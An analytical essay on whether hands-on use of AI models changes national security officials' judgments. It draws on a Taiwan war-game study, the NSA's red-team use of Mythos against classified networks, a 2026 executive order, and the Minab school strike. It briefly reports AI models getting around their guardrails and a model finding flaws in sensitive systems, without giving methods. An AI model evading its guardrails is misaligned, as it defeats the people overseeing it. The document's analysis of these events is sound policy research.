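War games put security experts under pressure closer to that of a real decision. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts, with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academia, play out a US-China crisis near Taiwan in 48 teams. The teams advised the president on how to respond and on when to use a new AI-enabled weapon, then planned again after the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members.

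The researchers told some teams that the weapon's AI was highly accurate and others that it wasn't, and they varied how well trained its crew was. Neither detectably changed what the teams recommended, but China's behavior did. The officers in Lushenko's study, by contrast, said that precision raised their trust. Perhaps trust in a system affects decisions less than surveys imply, because in a crisis people attend mainly to the adversary, or perhaps about 12 teams for each combination of accuracy and training were too few to reveal a moderate effect.

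Lamparth and colleagues then had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. For GPT-4 the number was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9. The simulated players agreed with each other far too easily, and telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their decisions.

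An expert who wanted a model to stand in for a human team would therefore have been more impressed by GPT-3.5 than by the two more capable models that followed it. Experience with one model can mislead people about the next, even when the next is better in most respects. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the numbers do not measure how current models would play the game.

The humans and the models played separately, and the experts did not use the models, so the experiment can't show whether playing with a language model changes an expert's opinion of it. A similar study could test this with fairly little extra work. The researchers already surveyed the human players before and after the game, and a new study could also let half the teams consult a current model, then ask all of them what they think it can do.

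### What people think AI can do

Estimates of AI's abilities are the hardest of these judgments to study because those abilities keep changing. The aircraft surveys included one rough measure, a question about whether AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. About 46% of the full nine-country sample agreed that it is. In the comparison with West Point, young adults agreed by a margin of 27 percentage points, while cadets disagreed by a margin of 7 points.

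The cadets had more background in AI than the public and were both more excited about it and more worried about its dangers, yet they were less convinced that it outperforms people. This doesn't fit the simple idea that contact with AI raises people's estimates of it. But the question wasn't about a specific task, and an AI can be much better than a person at one job and much worse at another. The public answered in 2022, when "no" was a more reasonable answer than it was in 2025, when the cadets answered.

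*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) presents an effort by the Institute for Security and Technology and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, to survey policymakers, military planners and technical experts about AI timelines and the chance of losing control of advanced systems. These more specific questions are closer to what intelligence agencies have to judge when they assess a rival's AI program. The answers can show what officials believe, but a single survey that compared heavy users with light ones would have the same self-selection problem. Forecasts about losing control also can't be scored until it is too late to be useful, so questions about tasks that a model can attempt this month would better test whether use makes people more accurate.

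### Months of use, and models that keep improving

The aircraft task took minutes, and participants got no feedback on the AI's advice during the real rounds, so they could not learn how reliable it was. Real users can learn this, but only if they find out when the tool is wrong.

Earlier research on automation is mixed. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Lushenko cites research by Glikson and Woolley, which found that high initial trust in AI declines as people see it underperform and make mistakes. The findings are compatible if the effect of experience depends on how often people see the tool fail.

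Suppose an official sends a chatbot two questions a week, about the average for GenAI.mil's users in its first months, and checks every answer. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, the official will find a mistake every two or three weeks. If it is wrong 1% of the time, finding one will take about a year, or about ten years if the official checks only one answer in ten. Users therefore learn less about a model's weaknesses as it improves. Time alone is unlikely to make them calibrated, so an agency that wants calibrated staff will have to show them known failures.

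Mistakes are also harder to find in a chatbot's answers. In the easier aircraft rounds, a participant could check the AI by looking at the picture again for a few seconds, but an analyst checking a summary of forty intelligence reports has to read the reports. The experiments may therefore understate how often people would accept a bad answer from a chatbot. On the other hand, a chatbot's user can ask where a claim came from or rephrase the question, which participants in the aircraft task could not do. Someone who has learned to do this may be less likely to accept a bad answer than anyone Horowitz and Kahn tested.

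Experienced users face a different problem when models improve. An analyst who spends 18 months with the same model on a closed network may learn its limits well, for example that it loses track of quantities when adding up fuel deliveries. If the next version adds them up reliably, her experience will lead her to reject good answers. She may then underrate current AI as badly as a colleague who has never used it, and more confidently, because she has seen the failures herself.

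## Case studies of agencies that tested frontier models early

A few US agencies got strong models months before others did, so outsiders can ask whether those agencies judged or acted differently. Experiments can measure how one person responds to a model's advice, but an agency's decisions involve many people. The specialist who tries a model rarely writes policy, and the official who signs the policy may know about the trial only from a short briefing.

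### Tracing a decision through secret records

Political scientists often study such questions by process tracing. They work out what steps must have happened if an explanation is right, then look for evidence of each. For example, if a spy agency's tests of a hacking model led the president to order checks on such models, the agency must have had the model before anyone drafted the order, its results must have reached the drafters, and the order should address problems the tests revealed.

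Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist, calls a check on dates like this a "hoop test" because an explanation has to get through it to remain possible. The theory is ruled out if the draft is older than the tests. If the tests came first, both the theory and its rivals remain possible. A "smoking gun", such as a memo in which a drafter cites the test results, would nearly settle the matter.

Secrecy hampers smoking-gun tests more than hoop tests. Outsiders can still run hoop tests because dates often leak or appear in public documents. But a memo about flaws in classified networks would itself be classified, so failing to find one means almost nothing. Outsiders can therefore rule out explanations of a secret decision more easily than they can confirm one. Leaks help only a little, because leakers choose what to reveal.

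### The NSA and Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because it could find and exploit flaws in software. It gave the model to around 40 organizations, mostly so they could look for flaws in their own systems, and named only 12 of them. On April 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. British intelligence agencies had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

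A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) two days later reported that CISA, which defends civilian federal networks, had received a briefing from Anthropic but not the model. The Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was reportedly testing the model, and the Treasury was negotiating for access.

The Treasury asked for access to Mythos before its officials had used it, which suggests that Anthropic's description or the news coverage was enough to make them take it seriously.

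An anonymous US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run an exercise in which Mythos identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. An attacker may be unable to exploit a real flaw because, for example, another layer of security blocks access to it.

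On June 11 Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that a US official later told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was a red-team exercise on internal networks.

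The narrower account is more believable because it describes the exercise and distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it. But nobody has said how many of the flaws an older model, or a good human team, would have found in the same time. The episode also shows how quickly a test result can get distorted as people pass it on. Warner had direct access to the agency's director and still apparently misunderstood the result, so one team's hands-on trial did not give its overseers an accurate picture of the model.

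The tests were not independent of the seller, Anthropic. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, adapting Mythos to particular jobs. They may have helped the agency get more out of the model than its own staff could have, but they also had an interest in the result.

### Why the NSA kept using it

A chip shortage gave the NSA a reason to keep using Mythos even though its maker, Anthropic, had been blacklisted. The newest versions of ChatGPT required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and the classified clouds didn't have enough of them. Mythos ran better on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorized the NSA to keep using Anthropic's model as a way around the shortage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies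 to catch up on AI* (2026), a syndicated New York Times story. The NSA's continued use of Mythos therefore doesn't prove that its staff had tried the model and found it superior.

The NSA would also have needed a separate agreement with OpenAI. The agency may have strongly preferred Mythos, but it was not choosing freely between the two companies' best models.

The White House also approved a secret request for $9 billion to get the agencies more computing power, which Congress still had to fund. To buy some sooner, it began moving $800 million from other programs. The agencies' inability to test or use the latest models prompted this decision, the most expensive one known in the case. Officials could see that the CIA should be able to run ChatGPT whether or not a particular answer from it had impressed them.

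### From Mythos to the June 2 order

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold for "covered frontier models". The NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting other officials. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They may refuse, and nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license.

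The dates are consistent with the theory that the NSA's experience led to this order. The agency was using Mythos by April 19, and the first publicly known draft of the order leaked on May 22. Warner's remark came nine days after the signing, so the public alarm it caused cannot explain the order, but officials could have known the test results privately before then.

The table compares each agency's reported contact with Mythos in late April with its role under the order. If authority had been based on experience with the model, the agencies that had tried Mythos should have received the biggest roles.

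| Agency | Contact with Mythos in late April | Role in the June 2 order |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Using it | Helps write the tests and decides which models are covered |
| Commerce Department | Reportedly testing it | Consulted on the tests and the access arrangement |
| CISA | Briefed, without access | Helps write the tests and advises on which models are covered |
| Treasury | Negotiating for access | Helps write the tests and leads a clearinghouse for software flaws |

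CISA and the Treasury got larger roles than Commerce, whose staff had apparently tried the model. CISA and the Treasury may have obtained access by June, but ordinary bureaucratic reasons better explain how the roles were divided. The NSA already handled classified work on hacking, CISA already defended civilian networks, and the Treasury deals with banks. There was also a turf dispute in May, when Commerce officials resisted a White House proposal to put an AI evaluation center inside the intelligence community, according to a Washington Post report cited in Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

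The edits to the executive order are the best-documented step in the process. Trump canceled a signing ceremony on May 21, telling reporters he "didn't like aspects" of the order. A draft leaked the next day, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed version nearly identical to it. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes: the period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the Commerce Secretary joined the list of officials to consult.

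Neither change looks like a response to test results. Officials alarmed by what Mythos had found would presumably have wanted more time with the next model, not less. Some people in industry had asked for 14 days, so 30 days was probably a compromise. The edits show that bargaining shaped the final draft, but not why anyone wrote the first one.

### What else could have produced the order

*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) attributes the administration's new caution to developments other than the NSA's tests. Anthropic had disclosed what Mythos could do, and experts soon realized that other companies, including some in China, had similar models or would have them shortly. Officials had also seen evidence of AI models getting around their guardrails, and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic had made them wary of depending on a supplier with its own rules.

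The order's contents fit both explanations. It told officials to prioritize defending national security systems within 30 days, as one would expect after an exercise that found security flaws in them. But it also promised help to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A test of classified networks would not have revealed anything about a rural hospital's software, whereas Anthropic's warnings concerned software in general.

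After the administration restricted Mythos in June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives outside government asked it to reverse the decision. Finley reported that they described Anthropic's Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of them regularly used other models for the same work, so they could make a comparison that an agency testing only Mythos could not have made, though as defenders they also wanted to keep a useful tool.

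Anthropic's disclosure was probably enough to prompt an order like this one. The NSA's tests may have added urgency and strengthened the agency's claim to run the evaluations, but no public document shows that they changed the order's text. A dated memo giving the drafters the red team's results would be good reason to think they did.

### "All the models"

Ten days after signing the order, the administration imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Some NSA analysts then learned they would lose Mythos 5. The official who spoke to The Economist's editor said the agency's red teams had lost Mythos too, because their authority to use it came through Anthropic's program for outside testers. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

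In August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." He said the agency had used AI in various forms for decades and that the change was in "what these models can actually do". His remarks are the closest thing to a public verdict from an agency that had used Mythos, but he did not say what had persuaded anyone. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean using a company's own service, running a copy inside a government network, or borrowing a model to test classified networks. Kosiba also did not say which models the NSA had or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one.

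The NSA breaks codes and hacks foreign networks, so it would want every good hacking tool whether or not it had tried one. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had made the same case in May without citing any test, saying it would be "insane" for the NSA not to have the most capable tools. Kosiba's wish for all the models, rather than more of Mythos, is slightly better evidence that the agency learned from experience, since one would expect it from people who had just lost a model overnight and seen rivals catch up with it.

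Semafor wrote that the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for hacking. A more restrained New York Times report in August, as summarized by Defense One, said the agency was using the model experimentally, to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well it could spot weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Use in everyday intelligence work seems to have been less advanced. In September the agency's cybersecurity chief, David Imbordino, said it was "looking at how to use an AI where we could triage so much more" of the data it collects, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026).

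Outsiders may find it harder to follow what the agency learns in future. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects that the order defines government access by a classified threshold, so outsiders cannot see the criteria. It adds that pre-release tests are a limited guide to a model's value in a real operation, because results depend heavily on the tools around the model and the user's skill. On June 26, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports are right, the government has ended one of the few public records anyone could use to check the NSA's conclusions.

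### The nuclear weapons laboratories

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put o1 or another of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists there and at the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) listed basic science, cybersecurity and nuclear security among the intended uses.

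The announcement came before the scientists had tried the models on Venado, so it is evidence of what managers expected, not of what users found. No before-and-after survey of the scientists is public. They would be unusually good subjects because a weapons physicist can check some of a model's answers against simulation programs and records of past nuclear tests, while an intelligence analyst who asks what a foreign general intends may never learn the right answer.

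Specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Anthropic's Claude in 2024 to see whether it could reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. They gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which the company used to build a filter that sorts harmful conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The filter was right 96% of the time in early tests, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025).

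In this case, the path from hands-on testing to action was short and fairly clear, though the account comes from the seller. The specialists were probably already worried before the tests, since they went looking for this danger. The tests gave them the detail needed to build a filter, such as which questions from a student resemble those of someone designing a weapon.

### Cyber Command's interchangeable models

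US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's hacking operations and defends its networks, shares a commander with the NSA. In spring 2026, Cyber Command was building systems that would let its operators switch between different companies' models. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, said the systems should even accommodate an "open-source made-in-China model" if operators wanted one, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*.

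Normally, a team that builds software around one model has to rewrite parts of it to use another. Cyber Command can avoid much of that work by putting a common connection between its programs and the models. The connection translates each request into the format the model requires, so the operator's program stays the same. Models still behave differently, so someone has to test each new one on the tasks it will be used for.

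Cyber Command did not need to judge any one model before choosing this design. Its leaders would have had less reason to prepare for replacements if they had been convinced that Mythos was far ahead and would stay there. Novotny said he was "zero percent concerned about politics", but the design is also an obvious precaution for a command whose parent department had just banned a leading supplier.

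The timing suggests that recent hands-on use was not the main reason Cyber Command received dedicated money for AI programs. The command first had such money in 2026, after years of preparation in the Pentagon and Congress, so someone had made the case for it well before Mythos existed. Trials of newer models could have influenced how the command spent the money, some of which it was using to pilot commercial AI.

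Switching easily between models could improve operators' judgment by letting them give several models the same task and see which fail. This teaches them more than long experience with one model. But they may never use any model long enough to learn its particular mistakes. Novotny's answer to that problem was to test each tool against the military's existing rules, such as those on sparing hospitals and schools, and never to "unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool".

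### Encryption warnings without hands-on use

In early December 2026, US officials urged a faster switch to new encryption because of unpublished discoveries about current cryptography. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings.

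Officials could take this seriously without using the companies' models. If a model finds a way to break a cipher, a cryptographer can check the method on paper or run it on a computer, and the result doesn't depend on what the cryptographer thinks of AI. An analyst can't tell from a written disclosure whether a model is good at summarizing intelligence reports, because that depends on how it handles thousands of different reports, and a disclosure can describe only a few.

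Within about a week, officials responded to one set of AI discoveries with a warning and to another with reassurance. The reassurance concerned separate results that one of Anthropic's models had found about the mathematics behind newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic published them on November 30. Three days later, the US standards agency said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

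The warning changed the pace of an existing policy. The NSA had announced measures on October 1 to protect national security systems against quantum computers, according to its *News & Highlights*. NSA cryptographers may also have used models to check or extend the companies' discoveries, in which case hands-on use played some part. But their expertise in cryptography almost certainly mattered more than any experience with chatbots.

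### Maven and the Minab school

The military used Maven heavily in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26.

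Palantir, Maven's supplier, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's Claude was reportedly still running in Maven at the time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

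These accounts can all be true. Suppose a database still listed a building as a military office years after a school had moved in. Software could retrieve that entry as designed, and an officer could still rely on it too much by approving the strike without asking how old the entry was.

Long practice might not have helped such an officer, because an outdated entry looks just like a current one on the screen. The officer may discover the error only after the strike.

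The campaign's speed may have left little time to check targets, though the headline figure exaggerates the problem. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but a hundred teams working in parallel would each have had about 2.4 hours per target. Planners had also probably prepared many of the targets before the war.

The case is fairly strong evidence that wide use of an AI system doesn't prevent a terrible mistake. It is much weaker evidence that using the system made the mistake more likely, because armies also struck the wrong buildings when they worked from paper maps, and nobody has published a comparison of Maven's error rate with that of an older method. The officials who blamed AI may have wanted to protect the people who approved the strike, and Palantir has an interest in blaming the data. To judge between these explanations, outsiders would need to know what Maven displayed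 about the school, when that information was last updated, and what happened to the warnings.
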